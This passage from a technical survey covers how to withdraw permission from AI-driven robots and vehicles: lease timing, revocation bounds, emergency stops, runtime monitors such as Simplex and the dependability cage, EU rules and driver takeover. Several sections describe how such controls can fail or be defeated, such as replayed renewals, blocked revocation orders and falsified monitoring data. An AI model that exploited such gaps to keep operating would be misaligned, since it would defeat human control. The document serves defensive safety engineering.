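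*Physical AI* avoids this by timing the lease on the robot's own monotonic clock, which only counts forwards and is unaffected by corrections to the time of day. The clock may still run slightly slow, but an error of 100 parts per million adds only 0.03 ms to a 300 ms lease.

The car's own clock cannot measure how long a renewal spent on the network, though. Suppose the supervisor lets go of the key while a renewal is stuck in a four-second stall. When the renewal arrives, its signature is valid and its sequence number is new, so the car starts a new lease well after the supervisor withdrew permission.

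*Physical AI* describes one remedy, a challenge in which the robot sends out a new, unpredictable number and starts a timer. A renewal counts only if it contains that number and arrives before a deadline on the robot's clock. This also defeats a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine renewal and sends it again later, because the recorded message contains an old number. In addition, the robot checks the sequence number and the supervisor's "epoch", a counter that changes when a new supervisor takes over. Otherwise, a delayed renewal from the previous supervisor could keep the robot moving against the new supervisor's wishes.

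### The upper limit on revocation time

With these rules, the machine stops within a known time even if no order to stop ever reaches it:

revocation time ≤ remaining lease + detection + switching + stopping

Detection time is the wait until the next local check. Switching time is how long it takes to hand control to the fallback and for the brakes to respond. For a remote supervisor, the remaining lease has to include any renewal still in transit, and the challenge deadline limits how late that renewal can arrive. The time a person takes to let go of the key also adds to the delay.

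The table applies this to a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with an assumed challenge deadline of 400 ms. The assumed hand movement, brake response and deceleration are the same as in the earlier calculation for an explicit stop order.

| Part of the limit | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of the key | 0.50 s | 15 m |
| Last renewal in transit | up to 0.40 s | 12 m |
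| Full lease | 0.30 s | 9 m |
| Detection, with a check every 10 ms | 0.01 s | less than 1 m |
| Switching and brake response | 0.27 s | 8 m |
| Braking | 6.00 s | 90 m |
| Total | about 7.5 s | about 134 m |

An explicit order that arrives normally stops the same car in about seven seconds and 120 metres. Relying on the lease to expire therefore adds about 14 metres to the stop in the worst case, but the limit holds even when the network fails completely. The workstation should still send the explicit order, because it usually ends the lease early, and it would shorten the stop much more if the lease lasted several seconds.

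*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) formally proves a similar limit for vehicle radio messages. Cars use digital credentials to sign the safety messages they send each other, and an authority must be able to revoke a car's credentials if it sends false messages. A hostile car could discard every revocation order, so the authority regularly broadcasts a heartbeat containing the current time and a list of revoked credentials. A secure chip in each car signs its messages, and the chip's clock advances only when it processes a heartbeat. If the hostile car withholds heartbeats from the chip, the clock stops, and other cars soon reject the car's messages as too old.

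The limit is twice the validity window because receivers accept messages up to one window old, and a receiver's own clock may be up to one window behind. The researchers verified the design with a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. In a variant whose chips have reliable clocks, any drift between those clocks adds to the limit. An honest car that loses contact for too long may also revoke itself, and the authority then has to restore it. Revocation stops a car's messages but does not stop the car from driving.

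Their design also shows why stop orders and renewals should travel in the same message. Earlier schemes sent them separately, so an attacker could block the revocation orders while letting the "still connected" signals, or heartbeats, through. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) had already suggested putting revocation requests inside the heartbeats. If a robotaxi's renewals contained any pending stop order, nobody could block the order without also ending the lease.

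An expiry date is of little use if it is far away. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes systems that let a misbehaving car's credentials run out instead of revoking them. A car that loads a week's credentials at a time can keep using them for up to seven days, and a car with three years' worth need not request more until they run out. *Nexus* (2026) tested much shorter leases in a system that directs requests from AI agents to devices and services. In ten paired trials, the researchers gave each network route a five-second lease and renewed half of the leases every two seconds. The renewed routes were available in all 240 lookups. The others disappeared between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration, a range that includes some measurement delay.

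### How short a lease can be

With a shorter lease, the car stops sooner after the supervisor withdraws permission, but false expiries become more common. In a false expiry, the car stops even though the supervisor still consents, because too many renewals went missing. On a fast road, such a stop can cause a crash.

A car whose permission is renewed every 100 ms should receive 36,000 renewals an hour. Suppose that 1% go missing, each independently of the others. A 300 ms lease runs out when three renewals in a row are lost, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. (The lease must be a few milliseconds longer than 300 so that the third renewal can arrive in time.) On average, the car would have 36,000 × 0.000001, or 0.036, false expiries an hour, which is one in about 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would have 108 false expiries an hour, or one every 33 seconds.

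| Lease | Losses in a row needed | False expiries per car per hour | In a fleet of 3,000, per hour | Extra travel at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 3 | 0.036 | 108 | none |
| 400 ms | 4 | 0.00036 | about 1 | 3 m |
| 500 ms | 5 | 0.0000036 | about 0.01 | 6 m |

Lengthening the lease to 500 ms reduces the fleet's false expiries to about one every four days but adds 6 metres of travel. If losses are independent, as this calculation assumes, the trade-off looks excellent.

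On a mobile network, losses usually aren't independent, because they tend to come in clusters. Suppose the average loss rate is still 1%, but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 360 lost renewals per hour then come in about 180 bursts, averaging two losses each. A quarter of the bursts reach three losses, so a 300 ms lease fails 45 times an hour in every car. One burst in sixteen reaches five, so a 500 ms lease still fails about 11 times an hour. The extra 200 ms cuts false expiries by a factor of four, compared with ten thousand if losses were independent.

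In an extreme case, all of the hour's losses could fall in a single outage of 36 seconds. Any shorter lease would expire once during the outage, while a longer one would hardly restrain a moving car. Fezeu and colleagues recorded half-minute slowdowns in Minneapolis, which suggests that long disturbances occur. However, those slowdowns affected large video streams sent from the car, and small renewals sent to the car may be disrupted less. *Physical AI* lists jitter, reordering, duplication and the length of disconnections among the factors to consider besides average delay and loss. The most useful measurement for choosing a lease length is the distribution of gaps between successive renewals on the roads where the car will drive.

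Renewing more often protects a lease against scattered message losses, but not against a long gap in coverage. A 300 ms lease renewed every 50 ms would survive five losses in a row, which makes false expiries almost impossible if losses are independent. But a 350 ms gap in coverage ends the lease however many messages the workstation sends during it. A second mobile network helps more, if the two networks do not fail in the same tunnel or depend on the same mast.

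The car can also slow down when the connection deteriorates. At 30 metres per second, it travels 9 metres during a 300 ms lease. At 13.4 metres per second, the lease could be 670 ms for the same distance, so the car could tolerate gaps more than twice as long.

### A working link and an attentive person

If the workstation renews a lease automatically whenever the supervisor is logged in, the lease proves no more than a heartbeat does. *Physical AI* addresses the same problem in software by allowing its supervising program to renew the lease only after completing a full monitoring cycle with valid data. If monitoring freezes, renewals must stop, even if another part of the program can still send heartbeats.

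Railways have long had to distinguish a driver who is present from one who is paying attention. A dead man's handle brakes the train when the driver lets go. It stops the train if the driver leaves the cab or falls away from the controls, but not if the driver slumps over the handle or daydreams while holding it. (Enabling switches on industrial robots address a related problem, a hand that clenches in panic.) A vigilance device, called an "alerter" in the United States, requires the driver to do something from time to time.

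The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the alerter's interval by a formula:

interval in seconds = 2,400 / speed in miles per hour

A locomotive's alertness timer runs for 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, with a tolerance of 10 seconds either way. Below 20 mph, it must run for between 110 and 130 seconds. The engineer can restart it by pressing a reset button or by moving the throttle, brake, horn or bell controls, so someone who is actively driving rarely needs the button. When the timer runs out, an alarm sounds, and newer locomotives must show a visual warning at least five seconds before that. If the engineer does not respond, the brakes come on.

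Because the interval is inversely proportional to speed, the train always covers the same distance before the alarm, two-thirds of a mile or about 1,070 metres. This is the same idea as lengthening a car's lease at lower speeds, but the distance would be too long for any road vehicle. It is acceptable for trains because signals keep other trains away. A US rule for passenger trains, published by FindLaw, requires the railway to consider both the maximum speed and the capabilities of the signal system when it sets the timing, and to document its reasons. Operators of remotely supervised cars would benefit from doing the same.

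An alerter can also accept a renewal that shows nothing about the driver. A US government notice, reproduced in Justia's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), discusses a crash at 45 mph. A horn sequencer, which repeats the horn signal automatically, had been running on the locomotive before the impact. While it ran, there were two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and then braked the train. The horn is one of the controls that restart the alerter's timer, but the evidence did not rule out that the engineer had been resetting it by hand. The sequencer stopped 44 seconds before the impact, and the alerter's interval at that speed was 53 seconds, so it probably had no time to act. A machine may therefore be able to renew the permission, and even a genuine renewal leaves a long period in which nobody has to be attentive.

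It makes sense for a remotely supervised car to use two leases, one inside the other. The workstation renews the car's 300 ms lease only while the supervisor's own, longer lease is valid, and the supervisor has to renew that one with a deliberate action, for example every 30 seconds. If the supervisor presses stop, the workstation ends both leases at once, and the short limit calculated above applies. If the supervisor faints just after a renewal, the car may continue for another 30 seconds, or about 400 metres at 30 mph. The design therefore has two revocation limits, and a manufacturer that quotes only the shorter one leaves out the harder case, in which the supervisor can no longer respond.

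A US rule published by FindLaw requires a remotely controlled locomotive to cut its traction and fully apply its own and the train's service brakes if the signal from the operator's portable control unit is interrupted for a set period of at most five seconds. A locomotive at 10 mph moves 22 metres in five seconds, but a car at 30 metres per second would move 150 metres, so the same limit would be far too long for a motorway. The rule also mentions a "man down" feature, which reacts when the control unit tips over, as it would if the operator fell.

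Drones need a different response, because cutting the motors in mid-air would be worse than flying on. In a typical lost-link procedure, the drone waits for a set time after losing the signal, then hovers, returns to its launch point or lands. The operator usually chooses the response before take-off. The waiting time works like a lease, but the flight home relies on mission consent, since nobody can supervise or correct it while the link is down. A long wait avoids needless returns after brief interference but lets the drone fly farther without anyone in control.

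### When permission should end before the timer does

Permission can become inappropriate before it expires. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, every change in what an agent is allowed to do raises a version number, the "authority epoch". In the main example, a trading agent's order is approved under epoch 41 and then waits in a queue. Before the order reaches the market, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. A gateway just before the market rejects the old order, which needs a new approval.

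A car has the same problem with manoeuvres that it has approved but not yet begun. Suppose it has permission to change lanes and is waiting for a gap when the supervisor restricts it to pulling over at the nearest kerb. The lease may still be valid because the supervisor wants the car to keep moving. A version number on the approval would let the car discard the lane change, as long as the car checks it after the last queue and directly before the steering and brakes. So far, the design has passed software tests with a simulated broker, but these don't show whether it works at the speed of a vehicle's control loop.

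Or proposes that permission should also depend on how much the machine still knows about its surroundings. The software considers every state the world could plausibly be in and finds the one in which the proposed action would break a safety limit by the most:

q(a) = max over possible states *s*, and over all limits *k*, of c_k(a, s)

Here c_k(a, s) measures how far action *a* would exceed limit *k* in state *s*, and is zero or negative when the action respects the limit. The machine may act only if q(a) is zero or less. As its last observation gets older, more states become possible, so q(a) can rise above zero even if no new information points to a problem.

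This gives designers a physical basis for choosing the length of a lease. Take Or's warehouse robot, which moves at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop. Suppose it last saw 2.3 metres of clear floor, and a person just beyond that might walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The clearance it can count on shrinks by 2.7 metres every second and falls below 0.95 metres after half a second. A lease of one second would be too long here, even with a perfect network and an attentive supervisor. (A full calculation would also include the person's steps while the robot brakes, which shortens the time further.)

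Or's paper is a literature review with a proposed framework and no experiments. In the framework, the software can allow or refuse an action, modify it, switch to a fallback or refer the decision to a person. But the calculation can fail if the list of possible states is incomplete. If the software has wrongly ruled out the person behind the pallet, q(a) stays below zero and the robot keeps its permission.

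A robot must still be able to brake after its permission ends, so its software cannot reject every command that lacks a valid lease. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a separate, narrow policy for such commands. The robot refuses ordinary actions (they "fail closed") if a signature is invalid, the mission has expired, its state information is out of date or the checking program reports an error. It can have advance permission for a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each is available only when the robot is in certain states.

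These restrictions are needed because the same action can be safe in one state and harmful in another. Releasing force frees a trapped hand but also drops whatever the gripper is holding. Returning to a safe position means moving, possibly through space that people have since entered, so it needs more checks than stopping. Chepuri and Srivastava present the emergency set as an option but do not test it.

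They also warn of a dangerous failure of the opposite kind, in which the checking program crashes and the controller starts carrying out the AI model's commands unchecked. Every command to the motors therefore has to pass through the check. Even then, *Physical AI* points out that two programs on the same computer can fail together if the operating system crashes or the power goes out.

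## Stopping a robot through hardware and monitors separate from its main software

A factory robot can stop even after the computer that plans its movements has crashed. Its emergency button and safety sensors use their own circuits or a small safety controller, which can cut power to the motors without the planning software. The joints usually have brakes that springs close and electric current holds open, so the arm also stops if the power fails. Keeping the safety system separate guards against a single crash disabling both the planning software and the program that checks the robot's permission to move.

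### Emergency, protective and normal stops

In an *emergency stop*, a person sees danger and presses a button. A *protective stop* usually needs no human decision, because a light curtain or laser scanner triggers it when somebody enters the robot's working area. A *normal stop* is for ordinary occasions such as the end of a shift.

ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robots, covers all three. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 revision requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives the default requirements for four of these functions.

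| Safety function | What it does | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions assigned to the protective device | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

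Performance level (PL) and safety integrity level (SIL) are two scales for how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, meaning it would not work when someone needed it. PL c allows up to three such failures per million hours of operation, and PL d allows up to one. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year could therefore have up to twelve emergency stop failures a year at PL c and up to four protective stop failures at PL d.

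The emergency stop button may therefore be less reliable than the sensor that stops the robot automatically. ISO accepts this because it treats the emergency stop as a backup. ISO (1996), an early edition of the emergency stop standard, ruled out using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety measures. But on a robot with no fence and a supervisor standing beside it, the button may be the main way to withdraw permission, so the designer should choose the higher level for it.

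The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, deals mostly with how people behave in an emergency. IDEC, which makes industrial switches, reproduces many of its clauses in a guide, *ISO13850*. The stop function must always be available. The button is red, and any background is yellow. It should carry no text, because someone who cannot read the label might hesitate, and it should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. One button normally stops the whole machine, but designers may divide a large installation into clearly marked sections if stopping everything would create new hazards.

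After a stop, the machine stays still until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must only allow a restart, not start the machine, and the instructions must tell users to look for the cause of the stop first. If several people work inside the danger zone, IDEC recommends a button that each person can secure with their own padlock. Any of them can then stop the robot, but it cannot restart until all of them have removed their locks.

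The normal stop is for a person who wants the robot to stop working. IBF Solutions explains that it should end the movement safely, for example without dropping the load, and that ISO added it partly to discourage people from using the emergency button for routine stops.

### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising autonomous robots after deployment, uses them to distinguish stopping a robot from withdrawing its authority.

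| Stop category | Power | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The machine stops without control, through its brakes and friction |
| 1 | Goes off after the machine has stopped | The machine slows down under control |
| 2 | Stays on | The machine slows down under control and holds its position |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but a fast-moving arm can leave its planned path while the brakes close. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path if the motor controllers still work. Safety controllers therefore often run a timer that cuts the power after a fixed period, even if the arm is still moving. After a category 2 stop the robot can resume work quickly, but the arm still has power and a fault could move it, so a separate safety function has to check that it stays still.

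An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. A protective stop may also use category 2, which ISO (2025) matches with what EU machinery law calls an "operational stop", in which the motors keep their power.

### The switch that stops the robot when a hand lets go or clenches

Someone who teaches a robot new movements often has to stand within its reach. They hold a control unit with a three-position *enabling switch*, and the robot can move only while they press the switch halfway. If they let go or squeeze it all the way, the robot stops. After a full squeeze, they must release the switch completely before the robot can move again.

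The switch has a third position because some people let go of what they are holding when frightened, while others grip it harder. A two-position switch would keep the robot moving if the person tightened their grip.

The switch works like a permission lease that the hand continually renews. During such work the robot normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. If the person takes half a second to react and the robot takes another half-second to stop, the arm moves at most 25 centimetres. This revocation distance is very short, mainly because the robot moves slowly.

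### Wireless stop buttons

One risk of a wireless control unit is that someone grabs a unit that is switched off or connected to a different robot, presses its red button and nothing happens. According to IDEC, ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one emergency stop device that is always available on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also prevent confusion, for example with a button that lights up only when active, a cover that closes over an inactive button, or a proper storage place for unused units.

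The other risk is a lost signal. The control unit therefore sends a repeating signal, called a heartbeat, until someone presses the button, and the receiver stops the robot if no valid signal arrives within a set time. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, a mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels up to 45 centimetres before it begins to stop. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals.

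### How much distance a protective stop needs

A protective stop works only if the robot has stopped before a person reaches it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety devices, has long used this formula for the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard:

S = K·T + C

K is the speed at which the person approaches. T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement ends, including sensor and safety controller delays. C is an allowance for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it detects them. The 2024 edition splits C into two terms, but the reasoning is the same.

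If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second and the total stopping time is 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres (K·T) before the robot stops. If the sensor uses light beams with gaps wide enough for an arm, a usual allowance is another 0.85 metres, so the beams have to be at least 1.65 metres from the hazard.

If the stop had to wait five seconds for a supervisor to decide, K·T would rise to 8.8 metres, and few factories could keep that much floor empty around every robot.

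If the robot can move towards the person, its own travel adds to the distance. Suppose it approaches at 1 metre per second, and the half-second is made up of 0.2 seconds of reaction and 0.3 seconds of steady braking. It travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, so the two need 1.15 metres between them plus the allowance. Robots without fences can use this calculation continuously to slow down as people come closer, a method IBF Solutions calls speed and separation monitoring.

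A robot's stopping time depends on its speed, load and arm position. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes functions that limit stopping time and distance, and a binding annex on how to measure both. These provisions come close to setting an upper limit on revocation time, but they leave out the time a person needs to reach the stop button.

### When cutting the power does harm

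Cutting the power can injure someone if the machine needs power to hold itself or its load in place. A humanoid robot, for example, balances by constantly adjusting its motors. Suppose the power goes off while the robot is leaning by two degrees, with its centre of mass one metre above the floor, and its joints lock. Treated as a rigid rod with all its mass at that height, it hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, with its centre of mass moving at 4.4 metres per second. If the joints go limp, it collapses even sooner. Anyone closer to the robot than its own height is in danger.

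When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes lock and hold it up, but a gripper that depends on a vacuum pump or an electromagnet may drop its load. Locked brakes can also trap a person's hand against a table. Emergency stops must therefore not disable equipment for freeing trapped people, and ISO's robot standard has a section on moving the arm without motor power. In Eide and Holt's example, a care robot loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot simply shuts down, this safety measure may injure the patient.

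The rules described so far don't cover most of these machines. ISO excludes medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots from the industrial standard, which assumes a workplace closed to the public. ISO's emergency stop standard also exempts machines where such a stop would not reduce the risk. Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482.

ISO has been working since 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial robots that have to balance. It covers legged, wheeled and other machines with "actively controlled stability". Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers of humanoids for factories have to justify their own safe states.

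A standing humanoid is hard to stop because it needs working balance software to do so. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the robot can stand still as long as its balance software works. The robot could instead crouch or sit down and then switch off, a form of category 1 stop that takes a few seconds. In either case, the balance controller becomes part of the stop function and must be as reliable as the rest of it. Designers can help by separating the controller from the AI model that chooses the robot's tasks.

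### Stopping in stages

*ARC-2* proposes a sequence for cases in which an immediate stop may be harmful:

1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a restricted fallback mode.
2. It reduces its speed and freedom of action to the minimum needed to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. It completes the current action as far as that state, for example by returning the patient to a supported position or setting a load down.
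4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.
6. For the most serious events, such as a collision or excessive force, it may have to cut its power at once, whatever it is doing.

The robot can lose authority automatically, but it needs a person's approval to gain more. The severity of the response depends on the problem. If the robot can no longer recognise people, it must immediately restrict what it does, while a gradual change in its surroundings leads to a new certification review.

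The last step partly undoes the protection that the earlier ones provide. A care robot is most likely to exceed its force limit when a patient slips or struggles, and cutting the power "regardless of task state" could then make the robot drop the patient. In an emergency, such a robot would have to keep holding the patient under power or lower them in a controlled way.

Eide and Holt also set no time limits for the steps, leaving them to each deployment, and they have not tested the sequence. Without those limits, nobody can state the robot's revocation time. They leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function that needs a PL or SIL rating. It should have a rating if people rely on it to prevent injury. They point out that an attacker who falsifies the monitoring data could force a robot into a dangerous stop.

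### A simple controller that can replace a complicated one

A stop button works only if someone presses it and a light curtain detects only what crosses it, but a runtime monitor can intervene for many more reasons, including a dangerous command from an AI model. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software on running machines.

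Simplex combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is not proven safe, with a simple controller that engineers can analyse completely. A small decision program chooses which one operates the machine. The safety argument depends only on the simple controller and the decision program, so the advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

The decision program has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Let R be the set of *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The program checks the machine's state x at intervals of Δ seconds, and leaves the advanced controller in charge only if

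Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Reach(x, Δ) is the set of all states the machine could get into before the next check, whatever the advanced controller does. Every state in this set must be recoverable.

For example, a delivery vehicle approaches a wall at 5 metres per second. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so the vehicle needs 2.5 metres to stop from this speed. The program checks ten times a second, and the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the vehicle could travel 0.51 metres and reach 5.2 metres per second, from which it needs 2.7 metres to stop. Switching to the simple controller 2.5 metres from the wall would therefore be too late. The program has to switch while the wall is still at least 3.2 metres away, and earlier if the brakes respond slowly.

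*SOTER*, a programming framework for robots that Ankush Desai and colleagues published in 2019, builds this pattern into the software. A programmer supplies both controllers and a description of the safe states, and the framework generates the switching logic. That logic looks two checking intervals ahead and returns control to the advanced controller once the robot is well inside the safe region, so a single dangerous moment does not end the mission.

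A *control barrier function* corrects the advanced controller's commands instead of replacing it altogether. Engineers define a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, and allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α (alpha) sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. Suppose a robot has to stay half a metre from a wall, so that h = D − 0.5, where D is its distance in metres. If α is 1 per second, its speed towards the wall may not exceed D − 0.5 metres per second. That is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres, 0.5 at one metre and zero at half a metre. If the advanced controller's command is too fast, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so for a heavy machine h also has to include the braking distance.

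All three methods depend on correct measurements and a correct model of the machine. If the sensor misses a wall or the road is icier than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds. The decision program can also require human permission to keep the advanced controller in control. When a lease expires or someone presses stop, it switches to the simple controller, just as it does when the machine gets too close to a wall.

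### Trials of the "dependability cage"

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have combined a runtime monitor, which they call a *dependability cage*, with a remote operator, mainly on a parcel-delivery vehicle called PLUTO. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the monitor works.

The cage calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle. If the laser scanner detects more than a set number of points inside the zone, the cage treats them as an obstacle and triggers an emergency stop. It also triggers a stop if the camera image becomes too blurred, for example because leaves cover the lens. The remote operator then looks at the live pictures and chooses full autonomy, limited autonomy with a smaller safe zone and lower speed, or remote driving. If the operator cannot solve the problem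 remotely, someone near the vehicle has to help.

The cage can stop the vehicle on its own, but only a person can release it. In this respect, the cage is more like an emergency stop button than like SOTER, which returns control automatically.

Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery*, report a 2022 demonstration of the delivery vehicle PLUTO on a closed site in Hamburg. A partly parked car narrowed PLUTO's route between two delivery points. The cage stopped PLUTO one metre from the car, the operator switched it to limited autonomy, and it drove through the gap. The vehicle and the control room communicated over a local Wi-Fi network, which avoids most of the delays of a public mobile network.

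The 2025 paper adds tests with a one-eighth-scale model car and with PLUTO on a test track in Brunswick. The cage detected a static object on the track and a translucent bag over the camera, and requested an emergency stop in both cases. PLUTO's sensors were noisier than the model car's, partly because of sunlight, so the researchers first had to filter out false laser readings.

One reported result is inconsistent with the vehicle's stopping distance. The researchers drove PLUTO towards the object at 5 to 20 metres per second and write that the cage requested the stop "1 m before impact". With firm braking, the vehicle would need 2.5 metres to stop from the lowest speed and 40 metres from the highest. The researchers may mean that one metre remained after the vehicle had stopped, as in Hamburg. If they mean the moment of the request, the cage switched too late to avoid a collision.

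Aniculaesei and colleagues also designed the program that selects the driving mode so that software can check all its possible states. They argue that this check can show that the vehicle is safe throughout a handover if the delays between the sensors, the vehicle and the operator are negligible. That assumption is hard to meet, given the half-second loop that Provost and colleagues measured on a commercial network. The check can confirm that the modes follow one another in the right order, but not that a stop comes early enough.

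In the most recent trials, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026) tested two further monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One compares what different AI models perceive. To test it, the researchers placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera-based model classified the box as a truck, while the laser-based model did not identify a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The full design relies on a majority vote among several models, but two models that disagree cannot form a majority, so stopping was the only cautious response.

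The other monitor detects scenes that differ from the AI's training data. It stopped the car for a person lying in the road, a posture missing from that data. The researchers then retrained the AI on the recorded scene and repeated the test. This time the AI recognised the person and the monitor did not trigger a stop. They present this as an improvement, but the car now depends on its ordinary driving software to avoid the person. The main advantage of Simplex is that its safety component is simple enough to verify, and this monitor lacks that advantage because it is also a neural network.

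The trials so far have shown that the cage can stop a vehicle and wait for a person, but all of them were demonstrations of a few prepared scenes. None of the papers reports how often the monitors missed an obstacle or stopped the vehicle unnecessarily. The 2026 design also includes a simpler perception system without AI, which should let the car continue carefully after a warning, but the researchers have not yet tested switching to it.

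### What EU law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Eide and Holt read this as requiring a safe halt, not necessarily an immediate shutdown. On that reading, a care robot may lower its patient before it stops. The article sets no time limit for reaching the safe state.

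The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports the new dates and notes that the human oversight requirements have not changed. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the act is expected to take full effect.

| Law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, policing and the management of road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
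| AI Act, Annex I | AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws | August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots, mobile work machines and other machinery, but not type-approved road vehicles | 20 January 2027 |

Robots mostly come under Annex I. Their AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the regulated product itself, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A robot arm with AI planning software and a conventional safety circuit may therefore fall outside Article 14, while an AI person detector that triggers the protective stop is much more likely to be covered. Machinery manufacturers have lobbied for exemption from the act's direct requirements, so they would do well to check the amended version of Annex I before planning for August 2028.

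The 2006 Machinery Directive requires an automatic stop when a signal is lost. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it, is more flexible and requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A balancing robot could meet this requirement by sitting down before it switches off.

The regulation also has rules for mobile machines that work without a permanent operator, such as autonomous construction machines. Where relevant, they need a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns of danger. The supervisor may use it only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

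A manufacturer that follows ISO 10218 can presume that its robot meets the safety requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the EU recognised the 2025 edition for this purpose on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, about four months before the new regulation applies.

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act sets the stopping rules for a robotaxi. The Machinery Regulation excludes robotaxis, and the AI Act lists road vehicles in a part of Annex I to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The EU only has to take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

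## Handing control back to a person in the vehicle

A car with a driver's seat can return control in two ways. In an *override*, the driver takes control without being prompted, usually by steering or braking. This withdraws permission, so the car should give up control quickly. In a *takeover request*, the system prompts the driver to take control, and the car needs a safe way to continue if the driver doesn't respond.

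*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has detailed rules for both. It covers automated lane keeping systems, a kind of level 3 system, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car may drive itself at up to 60 kilometres per hour, or up to 130 if it can change lanes during a minimal-risk stop.

These rules took effect in January 2023, and their takeover period still seems to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists later amendments on subjects such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, but describes none of them as changing that period. It also lists the next amendments, due for a vote in March 2027, which concern approvals in several countries and manufacturers' safety management. Another proposal, prepared for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN rules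 on automated driving.

### When the driver takes over unasked

If the system switched off at the slightest touch of the steering wheel, a driver who knocked it with a knee while reaching for a bottle would leave nobody steering. But requiring a long, hard pull would force a driver swerving around debris to steer against the system's resistance. Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer set the exact threshold, which must specify both a force and a duration and vary with whether the driver is attentive. The system counts drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task.

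| What the driver does | Immediate effect | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers beyond the threshold | Overrides the automatic steering | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides the automatic speed control | Only if the driver is also holding the wheel |
| Presses the accelerator | May override the automatic speed control | Only if it does, and the driver is also holding the wheel |
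| Switches on the indicator | Starts a takeover request | Not by itself |
| Uses the off switch | Ends automated driving | Yes, once the system has ruled out an accidental press |

A driver who brakes without holding the wheel therefore slows the car but does not have to steer it yet. Braking hard enough to seem deliberate starts a takeover request. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. It must be on the steering wheel, or the car must confirm in some other way that the driver is in control of the steering.

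After the automation switches off, the car must not change to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed, because the driver might believe the automation is still on. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays available.

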